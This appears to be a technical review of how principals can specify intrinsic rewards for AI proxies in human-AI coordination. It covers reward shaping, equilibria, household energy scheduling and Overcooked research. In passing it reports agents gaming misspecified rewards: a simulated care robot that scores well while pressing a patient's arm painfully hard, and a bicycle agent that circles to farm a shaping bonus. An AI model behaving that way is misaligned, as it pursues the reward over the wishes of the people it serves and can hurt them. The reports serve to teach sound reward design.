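# How people can specify preferences for the intrinsic reward of an AI proxy in human-AI coordination

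## Human-AI coordination, AI proxies and intrinsic rewards

Human-AI coordination is the area of AI research that studies tasks whose result depends on the choices of both people and AI systems. Such tasks include card games that a person and a program play as a team, driving in mixed traffic, and running household appliances on a shared power grid. An AI agent that takes part in such a task, either in place of a particular person or as that person's teammate, is an *AI proxy*, and the person whose preferences it should follow is its *principal*. A *partner* is any other party, human or machine, whose actions affect the result.

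Teammates can often reach the same task score in several ways, and the person an AI proxy represents may care a lot about which way they use. Designers therefore add an *intrinsic reward* to the score inside the agent to represent that person's preferences. The person has to provide the information for this reward, and how best to obtain that information is still an open question.

### Rewards, policies and games

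Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses γ = 0.99 for its simulated players, so a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value.

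With two learners, the setting becomes a two-player Markov game. The environment has a current state, which each player may see only in part. Both players act, and each receives a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions, possibly with some chance involved. Both players receive the same reward in a fully cooperative game, but their rewards can conflict in other games. In either case, how well one player's policy performs depends on the other player's policy.

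### Equilibria and conventions

Suppose two cars meet on a road that has no rule about sides. If both keep left or both keep right, each driver scores 1. If they choose differently, they crash and both score 0. "Both left" is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. "Both right" is another, and the scores favour neither. A *convention* is one such workable arrangement, and it works only if all parties use it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the side of the road among the local conventions that a self-driving car has to understand. A car trained only against copies of itself could score perfectly in training and still drive on the wrong side when it meets human drivers.

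Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, built a small game, Say-Select, that has the same trouble in a less obvious form. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which −1. Bob, blindfolded, cannot. Alice may only say a number from 1 to 5, after which Bob takes a ball or quits, and any ball he takes goes back on the table worth −1. Most people would have Bob take the ball Alice names and quit when she repeats herself. But a scrambled code, in which "3" means ball 5, scores just as well once both players have learned it, and ordinary reinforcement learning can land on any of these codes. (Hu and Sadigh use "equilibrium" loosely, for any joint policy that is optimal or close to it.)

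Sometimes the parties also disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the game Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes simulations of this game and reports that, in one pairing, each player held out for its favourite and both earned nothing.

### Partner and representative

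One of the two jobs an AI proxy can have is to be the principal's own partner, as in Say-Select. The principal plays the game too, sees what the proxy does, and can adapt to it. The principal's preferences are about how the two of them should work together.

In the other job, the proxy represents the principal to third parties, usually while the principal is away. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households that let such agents schedule their appliances. For each appliance, the household specifies the earliest, preferred and latest start times, and puts a dollar value on the inconvenience of each hour's deviation from the preferred time. In the paper's worked example, two households want to run identical appliances for ten hours from the same time, and power costs twice as much per unit when both run at once. If both start at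 the preferred time, each pays $500. Moving by one hour would save a household $25 on power but cause $30 of inconvenience, so neither moves. This is the only equilibrium, and it costs the pair $1,000. If one household moved by ten hours, the total would fall to $800, but neither proxy has a reason to make that move, because the household that moved would bear $550 of this and its neighbour only $250.

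The literature usually uses "human proxy" to mean something other than either of these jobs. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), the "human proxy agent" is a program that takes the place of a human player when researchers test their agent. It doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so "human model" is a clearer name for it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) uses the phrase differently. Its "human-proxy reward function" would be a formula that predicts people's opinions of an AI teammate and replaces those opinions during training.

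### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The *task reward*, also called extrinsic reward, is the one the environment gives for the task itself: points, deliveries, a power bill with a minus sign. The intrinsic reward is a further term that the designer adds inside the agent. The agent then learns from the sum:

r = r_task + λ r_int

The weight λ sets how much r_int counts relative to r_task. In the household example, r_task is minus the power bill, r_int is minus the number of hours between the actual and preferred start times, and λ is 30, the dollar value of an hour's inconvenience. Lowering λ to 20 changes the proxy's behaviour. Each hour of shift still saves $25 but now incurs a penalty of only $20, so if the neighbour stays put, the proxy does best to shift by the full ten hours. In each of the two resulting equilibria, one household moves and the other doesn't, and each household prefers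 the equilibrium in which the other moves.

Notation varies between papers. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, add the intrinsic reward to the game's payoff and leave the weighting to the parameters of the intrinsic term. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) puts weight β on the game's payoff and 1 − β on the intrinsic reward. For any β above zero, this is equivalent to adding the intrinsic reward with weight λ = (1 − β)/β, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

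Papers also use the label "intrinsic reward" for different things, which adds to the confusion. Perera and colleagues count inconvenience as part of the basic cost and reserve "intrinsic reward" for a bonus that the agent earns when it has given up some advantage of its own, others pay less as a result, and costs are below average for everyone. The designers added this bonus to encourage turn-taking; no household asked for it. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses intrinsic reward to push the agent to develop clearly distinct skills for different partners, which is again a training aid and not anyone's preference. Readers therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether r_int represents a principal's wishes.

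Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when a person does something because it is enjoyable in itself, and the first uses of the term in reinforcement learning stayed close to that meaning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Singh, Barto and Chentanez put an agent in a simulated playroom and rewarded it for changes in light or sound in proportion to how badly it had predicted them. Flicking the light switch brought a large reward at first. As the agent's predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to harder things, eventually a fourteen-step sequence that made a toy monkey cry out. This kind of intrinsic reward is an exploration bonus, a sort of artificial curiosity.

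The other use of "intrinsic motivation" is much wider. Hughes and colleagues worked with Clean Up, a game in which five players pick apples that stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. They report that the field now applies the phrase to any interpretable term added to a reward function, and they cite the 2005 paper for this, although that paper's own definition is narrower. Their examples include a penalty for earning far more than the other players and, in their own model, a penalty for having a worse reputation than one's peers. They add that such terms are mathematically the same as reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to change how or what an agent learns. The difference is that an intrinsic term is interpreted as something inside the agent. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010)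 had already concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. A preference about how to share work or when to run an appliance fits only the wider use.

### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes an agent's reward from what its designer wants. In the paper's evolutionary terms, a fitness function judges an agent's whole life from outside, while a reward function inside the agent drives its learning. The best reward function is the one that leads to the most fitness, even if it looks nothing like the fitness function.

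In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and many produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01). But some reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so much that the animal did not eat often enough.

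*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives a human designer the role of evolution in choosing an agent's reward. The agent hunted for worms in three corridors, and when it could plan only a few steps ahead, it often had no worm within its planning range. A bonus for actions it had not tried recently made it search systematically and eat more. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, gained nothing from the bonus. So the reason to give an agent a reward other than the designer's objective is to compensate for the agent's limits.

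The two functions have different work to do. As Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, put it, the objective evaluates behaviour and the reward guides it. The designer's problem is then to find

R* = argmax_R E[U_O(h)]

where h is the history that results when reward R guides the agent, U_O is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over chance. Bratman and colleagues are explicit that this takes U_O as known. With an AI proxy it is not known, because the standard of evaluation is a person's preferences, and that person is often not the designer. The person may also notice things the agent cannot. The formal treatment in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this, with a designer who holds the preferences and may observe more than the agent that does the maximising. A householder hears the machine at night; the scheduler sees only prices.

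A reward can thus differ from the objective and still help achieve it, as the thirst penalty did. The danger is *misspecification*, where the reward puts the wrong value on something the principal cares about.

### From preference to joint outcome

The path from what a person wants to what happens has five stages: preference, specification, intrinsic reward, learned policy and joint outcome. In the household case, the *preference* is to run the appliance at the usual time unless that is too expensive. The *specification* is what the householder enters, which is three times of day and a figure of $30 an hour. The designer's code turns this into an *intrinsic reward*, a penalty for each hour the run is shifted from the usual time. Training produces a *learned policy*, which picks a start time based on the day's price table. The *joint outcome* is both households' schedules and bills, which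 depend as much on the neighbour's policy as on the proxy's.

A disappointing outcome is weak evidence about which step failed, because any of them can. The householder may misjudge how annoying a delay is, the device may have no field for noise, or training may stop at a poor policy. In the $1,000 example, every earlier step works, yet both households pay more than they would by taking turns. Perera and colleagues studied six households whose agents each learned to cut their own costs, and found that the highest cost was more than double the highest under optimal central scheduling.

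People can specify preferences in three ways. They can make a *statement* of the preference, either in numbers, such as the household's, or in words, such as Hu and Sadigh's instruction to Bob to select the same number as Alice. They can give *feedback* on behaviour they have seen by rating it, correcting it or choosing between two attempts. They can also give a *demonstration* by doing the task themselves, and a program then infers what they wanted from what they did.

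Statements would be enough if people could write out everything they wanted, but one obstacle is the number of possible policies. Even in Say-Select, if Bob remembers only Alice's last two words, he faces 25 cases with six possible actions in each, which allows some 28 billion billion policies. The principal also usually doesn't know which policy is best, and Sorg and colleagues pointed out that this is why designers give agents goals instead of hardwiring their behaviour. Goals are shorter to write than policies, but they leave things out. In a simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

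People may also not know in advance what will matter to them in an AI partner. The participants in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) preferred partners that considered their intentions and left them something meaningful to do, and the AI's performance did not significantly influence their preferences. Someone who had to specify a reward before playing might well have chosen the score.

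## How an added reward changes what the agents settle on

Suppose a proxy and its partner each choose A or B. Both score 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The principal prefers A, so the designer gives the proxy a bonus b whenever it plays A. Each cell below gives the proxy's total first and the partner's second.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy plays A | 10 + b, 10 | b, 0 |
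| Proxy plays B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Without the bonus, "both A" and "both B" are equally good equilibria. Any b above 0 makes "both A" better for the proxy. But if the two have already settled on B, a proxy that switches to A alone gives up the 10 points for matching and collects only b, so it has no reason to switch until b exceeds 10. A small bonus therefore leaves both equilibria in place, and a proxy with b = 2 may go on playing B indefinitely.

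A small bonus matters more while the partner is still undecided. If the partner plays A with probability q, the proxy can expect 10q + b from A and 10(1 − q) from B, so A is the better choice when q is above (10 − b)/20. Without a bonus, the partner has to play A more than half the time for A to be better. With b = 2, more than 40 percent of the time is enough. If the partner plays B four times out of five, b has to exceed 6.

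Once b is above 10, the proxy plays A whatever its partner does. A partner that learns will also switch to A, and "both A" is then the only equilibrium. But if a person always plays B out of habit, both score 0 in every round. This problem doesn't show up in the proxy's own total, because b is more than the 10 it could get by matching.

The result also depends on what triggers the bonus. If the designer adds b only when *both* play A, a lone switch from B earns nothing, so "both B" remains an equilibrium however large b is. The proxy does better with A when q is above 10/(20 + b). A large bonus makes this threshold very small, but the proxy still won't play A against a partner who always plays B.

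### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning, and it can go wrong even with a single agent. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point. In a simple version of the problem, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so the agent earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

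Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3. The round trip costs the agent 2, exactly as it did before.

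Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(s₀) if the potential is zero wherever the task ends. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so every policy gets the same addition and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may lead the agent to a worse policy. The exceptions are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to them.

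In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several learners. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy the remaining agent could choose, so it doesn't change whether that agent would gain by switching. The equilibria are therefore the same, however many agents receive shaping.

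Which equilibrium the agents reach can still change. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which the first agent sends the pair either to a safe state, which pays 9, or to a state where they must pick the same action. Matching there pays 10 and a mismatch costs 10. They repeated each experiment 100 times:

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72 percent of cases |
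| Potential highest for the matching state | Matching in 100 percent |
| Potential highest for the mismatch state | The safe option, with matching at 0 percent |
| Plain bonuses, the largest of 30 for a mismatch | Mismatching |

The misleading potential steered the agents away from the best equilibrium, but it couldn't make them settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium of the game. The plain bonus could, because a mismatch then gave them 20 (the bonus of 30 minus the penalty of 10), more than the 10 for matching. Faster learning didn't mean a better result. Agents with the misleading potential settled after about 10,000 rounds, while agents without shaping took about 29,000.

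A second proof in the same paper explains why potentials have this effect. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much each action is worth in each state. Potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting that table at Φ instead of at its usual values. Experience then corrects the estimates, but by the time one agent has corrected its table, the other may have adapted to the behaviour that the initial estimates produced.

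### Preferences that cost points

Because potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy, it cannot make "both A" worth more to the proxy than "both B", though it can at most make the pair more likely to find A. In Devlin and Kudenko's game it can't favor one way of matching over the other, since both lead to the same state and so have the same potential.

The limit is more serious when a preference conflicts with the task reward. In the electricity study, one household has a neighbour who runs an identical appliance at the usual time. If the task reward is minus the power bill, the household scores −500 for starting at the usual time and −250 for starting ten hours later, but the householder would rather pay the extra $250 than wait. A potential-based term shifts both scores by the same amount, so the proxy will still choose the delay. To respect the preference, the designer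 needs a term that changes the two scores by different amounts. A penalty of $30 for each hour of delay lowers the score of the later start to −550 and leaves the other at −500, so the proxy will start at the usual time. A potential that isn't zero at the end of the day could have the same effect, but then the cancellation is incomplete and the guarantee no longer holds.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse for games with several players, which is that if an added reward is not potential-based, there is *some* game in which it changes the equilibrium. Their counterexample is a choice between a direct route and a detour to the same place. Suppose the added reward gives Δ more for the detour, and the task gives Δ/2 for the direct route. The direct route is then best without the added reward,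 and the detour is best with it. The equilibrium doesn't have to change in every game. In the two-choice game, a bonus of 2 for playing A is not potential-based, yet both matching equilibria remain equilibria when it is added.

An added reward term that can change the equilibria is a hazard for a designer who only wants faster learning, but a principal whose wishes conflict with the task score needs one. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, so an error in the term can lead to behaviour that neither scores well on the task nor matches what the principal wants.

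### When the added reward fades out

Designers can also keep shaping from distorting the final behaviour by removing it before training ends. This is common in research on Overcooked, a simplified cooking game in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for 20 points. An untrained agent almost never completes this sequence by accident. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) therefore gave their agents small rewards for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and picking up the soup. They reduced these rewards steadily to zero over 1 to 7 million steps of play, depending on the kitchen layout and the training method, so that by the end the agents were rewarded only for deliveries.

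Suppose the household's designer did the same with the inconvenience penalty, reducing it from $30 an hour to zero. Once the penalty drops below the $25 that each hour of delay saves on power, the proxy does best to delay by the full ten hours. If it keeps learning for long enough, it ends up with the schedule the householder wanted to avoid.

A preference between equally good conventions is more likely to last after the bonus fades. If b in the two-choice game starts at 12 and fades to zero, the pair may learn to play A and keep playing it, since "both A" is an equilibrium without the bonus too. But the reward no longer favours A, so if the proxy trains further with partners who play B, it will learn to play B.

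Rewards for the same kitchen events can also represent preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained simulated partners with hidden rewards of −5, 0 or 5 points for events such as picking up an onion or a soup. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used the same approach with larger values. Some of their partners lost 20 points for delivering a soup, enough to cancel the score for the delivery. These rewards define what the partner likes and dislikes, so fading them out would turn it into a different partner. A reward for picking up a soup can therefore be a temporary training aid in one study and a lasting preference in another, even though the two look alike in code.

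Some intrinsic rewards should disappear, even when their name suggests a connection with a person's wishes. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) trained Overcooked agents with a "human-motivated" intrinsic reward. At each step, the program works out what the agent would have observed if only the human had moved. It then compares the probability of the agent's actual choice with the probability of its choice in that situation, and gives a larger reward the further apart the two are. A second intrinsic reward is larger for actions that the agent's current policy makes less likely. An action with a 10 percent probability receives a reward of 2.3, and one with a 70 percent probability receives 0.36.

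Both terms encourage exploration. The formula uses the human's actions, but the human never says or shows which outcome is better, so a person who hated crowded kitchens would produce the same kind of bonus as one who didn't mind them. Hao and colleagues switch both terms off after 100 to 300 rounds of training, depending on the layout, which is sensible for an exploration aid. When they used the intrinsic rewards without their scheme for adjusting and ending them, performance in one layout became unstable after about 100 rounds.

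With the full method, agents earned about 20 percent more from deliveries in the layout called Cramped Room than agents trained on the game's rewards alone. In another layout, their performance levelled off after about 130 rounds of training instead of 210, or 38 percent fewer. The gain was smaller in Coordination Ring, a confined layout that agents can explore thoroughly without help. The partners in these tests were models trained to copy recorded human play. Hao and colleagues mention a preliminary trial in which the agents coordinated better with real people than with the models, but give no figures for it. The results are evidence that the agents learned to cook more soup, but they do not measure whether people liked how the agents did it.

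### Households that take turns

The electricity study by Perera and colleagues combines a term that carries the household's preference with a second one that the designers chose. The paper writes the household's dollar figure for an hour's inconvenience as η. Of the three start times the household enters, the earliest and latest are hard limits. Between them, a start at time s adds a cost of

η × |s − preferred time|

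This simple form of preference penalizes each hour of deviation equally, whether early or late, and a household that feels differently has no way to enter that. No actual households entered preferences in the study. The researchers drew preferred times from Australian solar-home records and picked η at random between 0 and 10 for their larger simulations.

In the two-household example, where η is 30, both households keep to their preferred time and together pay $1,000 when they could pay $800. To study when proxies might avoid this outcome, Perera and colleagues reduced the example to a game with two moves. The entries are costs, so lower is better.

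| | Neighbour keeps its time | Neighbour moves |
|---|---|---|
| Household keeps its time | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| Household moves | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

One unit is the extra cost each household bears when both run at the same time, which is $250 in the example. In these units, p is how far the inconvenience of moving exceeds that extra cost. Moving by ten hours causes $300 of inconvenience, $50 more than the congestion cost it avoids, so p is 50/250, or 0.2. Neither household gains by moving alone when p is above 0, but the pair's total cost is still lower if one of them moves, as long as p is below 1. In the example, both conditions hold for any η between $25 and $50 an hour.

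If the households play once, or for a known number of days, both keep their time. If they meet day after day with no fixed end, they could take turns. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight of tomorrow's costs relative to today's. A household that moves first and then alternates pays 1 + p today, nothing tomorrow, 1 + p the day after, and so on, for a total of (1 + p)/(1 − δ²). If both always keep their time, each pays 1 every day, for a total of 1/(1 − δ). The first total is smaller exactly when

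p < δ

The household that moves first is worse off today but better off tomorrow. With p = 0.2, moving first is worthwhile only if tomorrow counts for more than a fifth as much as today.

That makes turn-taking possible, but always keeping one's preferred time is still an equilibrium. Perera and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate which of the two a population of learners would reach. In this model, strategies that do better than average become more common. They set p to 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations from random starting mixtures of strategies. At δ = 0.51, which barely meets the condition for turn-taking, most runs ended with everyone keeping their preferred time. At δ = 0.95, more runs ended in turn-taking.

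The difference follows from the paper's payoff matrix. Suppose some neighbours would respond to a move by moving the next day, and the rest would never move. At δ = 0.51, moving first is worthwhile only if more than 97 percent of neighbours would respond. At δ = 0.95, about 10 percent is enough. This threshold is like the 50 percent threshold in the two-choice game, and an added reward can lower it in the same way.

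Perera and colleagues then added their bonus. It starts from the *cost of cooperation*, which is what the household actually paid minus what it would have paid with the best response to everyone else's demand. In the example, a household that moves by ten hours pays $550 when it could have paid $500 by staying, so its cost of cooperation is $50. The bonus is

I = Ω × (cost of cooperation) / (the household's total cost)

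where Ω is a large number. The conditions attached to it (lower prices for others, and costs below their recent averages for everyone) matter because the bonus grows with the sacrifice. Without them, an agent could earn more by giving up more, whether or not anyone returned the favour. The agent needs to see only total demand and prices, not its neighbours' preferences.

In the simplified game, the researchers set Ω to 100, which made the bonus for a turn-taking pair worth 49 units at δ = 0.51, compared with a congestion penalty of 1. The share of reciprocating neighbours needed to make the first move worthwhile fell from 97 percent to about half a percent, and the simulations now ended in turn-taking at both values of δ. The equilibrium in which nobody moves remained, because the bonus, like the one for "both A", depends on what both parties do, and a household that moves alone does not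 receive it.

Costs fell by about 25 percent at p = 0.5. A household that takes turns pays 1.5 units one day and nothing the next, an average of 0.75 instead of 1. But these units exclude the basic price of power. At the prices in the two-household example, p = 0.5 would cut the pair's combined cost by 12.5 percent, from $1,000 to $875.

The researchers also tried the bonus with reinforcement learning agents in the fuller electricity model. Two agents with one appliance each learned to alternate, and two agents with two appliances each found the cheaper of two equilibria more often than they did without the bonus. Whether this would work for a whole street is unknown, since the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances.

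Taking turns saves the household $200 over two days, because it pays $550 and $250 instead of $500 twice. But the household never asked its proxy to make sacrifices in the hope that a neighbour would reciprocate. The designers chose the bonus, its size and its conditions. In the one-appliance runs, whenever the agent earned the bonus, the training rule weighted the bonus at 0.99 and the household's actual cost at 0.01. A household could at least choose its own altruism weight, which sets how much the proxy counts other parties' rewards.

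Who chose the bonus matters more when only some households have it. Perera and colleagues paired a population of agents that had the bonus with one that did not, and both had lower costs than when neither had it. They conclude that a household can adopt such a proxy without being worse off. At low values of δ, though, the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters' proxies were more likely to move first. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, a household that moves first and then alternates saves less than 1 percent of its discounted cost, while its neighbour saves about 49 percent. A householder might accept that split or find it unfair, but the proxy can't determine which from the three start times and η.

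## Stating preferences as features, weights and social parameters

A household that can enter only three start times and η has no way to object to noise at night, or to ask that its neighbour take a turn. The simplest remedy is a longer form. The designer lists the things that might matter, called *features*, and the principal gives each one a weight. If φ_k measures how much of feature k occurs at a step and w_k is its weight, the intrinsic reward is

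r_int = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₙwₙ

The inconvenience penalty has one feature, φ, which is the number of hours from the preferred time, and its weight w is −30. A second feature could count the hours the machine runs after 10 p.m. If its weight is −15, the penalty for a ten-hour delay that makes the machine run for four hours after 10 p.m. is $360 instead of $300.

In this formula, each additional unit of a feature changes the reward by the same amount, regardless of the other features. Someone who minds noise only when guests are staying therefore needs a separate feature for noise during a guest's stay.

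### A cook who dislikes onions

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the fullest worked example of event weights. One of the paper's Overcooked kitchens, Distant Tomato, accepts soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. Each earns 20 points, and a mixed soup earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup earns more points overall. Agents trained on the game's points all learned to make onion soup. When such an agent played with someone who fetched tomatoes, it kept adding onions to the pot and spoiled the soup.

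Yu and colleagues model the tomato cook with a *hidden-utility game*. One player maximises the task reward. The other maximises a hidden reward that its partner cannot observe, and a solution is an equilibrium between the two. The hidden reward is φ·w, where φ records which events happened at that step. For Distant Tomato the researchers allowed these weights:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
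| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −5, 0, 5 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that leaves a paying soup possible | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that keeps the pot's best possible value | −10, 0, 10 |
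| Adding an ingredient that makes the soup worthless | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own points | 0, 1 |

The last weight determines whether the player cares about the score at all. Altogether the table allows 34,992 combinations.

A cook might have weights of −5 for taking an onion, 10 for taking a tomato, 1 for the game's points and 0 for everything else. A soup uses three ingredients and scores 20 points, so a tomato soup is worth 3 × 10 + 20 = 50 to this cook and an onion soup is worth 3 × (−5) + 20 = 5. But the cook also earns 10 for taking a tomato and leaving it on a counter, which is quicker than cooking. A player trained on these weights may cover the counters with tomatoes, so the weights probably don't describe someone who just likes tomato soup well.

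Training has two stages. In the first, the program draws 36 sets of weights at random and trains a pair of players for each set, one on the hidden reward and the other on the task reward. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the program counts how often each event occurs and keeps 18 hidden-reward players whose counts differ widely. It adds another 18 players by training six on the game's points and saving a copy of each at three moments in training. In the second stage, a new agent plays with partners drawn at random from these 36. The agent remembers the game so far, so it can learn to respond to signs that its partner is trying to get tomatoes.

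The researchers sample the weights at random, without asking anyone for theirs, to prepare the new agent for people it has never met. The agent's own reward is only the game's points, so it learns to score well alongside a partner who prefers tomatoes but gets no separate reward for satisfying that preference. For the method to represent a principal's preferences, the principal would have to choose the weights w, and the designer would have to add φ·w to the proxy's own reward.

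### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy one side of an equilibrium. They fix the partner's behavior at its best response to the policy and treat the partner as part of the environment, which leaves a problem with a single decision-maker. They then find rewards that make the given policy optimal in that problem.

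For that step, the proof gives players a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value and α is the size of the bonus. The differences in value between actions can therefore be calculated from the probabilities. For example, if α is 1 and a cook takes a tomato nine times out of ten and an onion otherwise, taking the tomato is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than taking the onion.

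A reward built this way has a separate entry for every action in every state, so it can be as long as the policy. The lemma does not extend to the eleven event weights, which cannot express some fixed policies. For example, a cook who wants onions in the left pot and tomatoes in the right one can follow a fixed policy, but the table does not distinguish the pots. The lemma also does not cover people who change their approach as they learn about their partner. Because the construction includes one arbitrary number for each state, many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

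### Tests with models, scripts and people

Paired with models that imitate recorded human players, the hidden-utility agent did little better than agents trained with more conventional partners. In one kitchen, it averaged 300 points from one starting position, compared with 292 for the best of those agents, and in two other kitchens it scored about the same as the best of them. The imitation models work only in kitchens without tomatoes, and their behavior varies less than that of the people whose games they were trained on.

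The difference was much larger with partners that followed a scripted habit. With a partner that only ever put tomatoes in pots, the agent averaged 278 points in Distant Tomato, while the three agents compared with it scored between 16 and 23. The researchers checked that none of the scripts matched a partner from training, though the preferences they had sampled included a liking for tomatoes.

Sixty volunteers then played, twelve in each of five kitchens. Over 90 percent had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first tried four agents freely and ranked them by how much they helped, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. They ranked the hidden-utility agent first in four kitchens. In the fifth, a narrow ring where players easily block each other, they ranked one other agent above it.

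The scores were more mixed. In Counter Circuit, teams with the hidden-utility agent averaged 155 to 158 points, about one soup more than the best rival's 135 to 137. In Many Orders they averaged 381 to 384, while no rival passed 335. There was no clear gain in the other three kitchens. In one of these, Distant Tomato, teams averaged 332 points from one position with the hidden-utility agent and 351 with the best rival.

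In Distant Tomato, the agent made fewer mistakes than the others. It put the wrong ingredient in a partly filled pot 0.21 times a game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents, and it was the only one that added tomatoes to a pot of tomatoes. But the volunteers had been told to maximise the score, which meant making onion soup, so the score is weak evidence of how well the agent served someone who wanted tomatoes. Yu and colleagues therefore treat people's own judgements as the more basic measure.

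### Nine preferences, and weights from 0 to 10

Later researchers kept the event weights but changed how the final agent uses the partners trained with them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a busier version of Overcooked, with rice, meat, mushrooms and dirty plates. The researchers defined nine preferences, each either encouraged or discouraged. For example, the reward for washing a plate is +20 or −30, and the reward for taking rice from its dispenser is +10 or −15. They split the preferences into three groups of three and trained one agent for each of the eight combinations within a group, 24 in all.

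A program then grouped recordings of these agents' games into clusters of similar behaviour, and the final agent learned a response to each cluster. During a game, the program uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action. The agent plays the response to the cluster whose predictions have been most accurate, with recent moves counting more, so it can adapt if the partner changes strategy partway through.

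In a study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents. Participants also found it more fluent and trustworthy than the comparison agent trained directly with the population of partners. With simulated partners, however, that simpler agent scored higher, 79 to 57, in a kitchen where neither player can finish a soup alone. The study is good evidence that varied partners help an agent adapt to people. It did not test whether people can state preferences, because the designers fixed all nine preferences and the questionnaires covered workload, trust and satisfaction.

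*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) gives six features weights from 0 to 10. Three features reward events, such as putting an ingredient in a pot, and three reward being close to something, such as the soup. The weights are never negative, so they can't represent a dislike.

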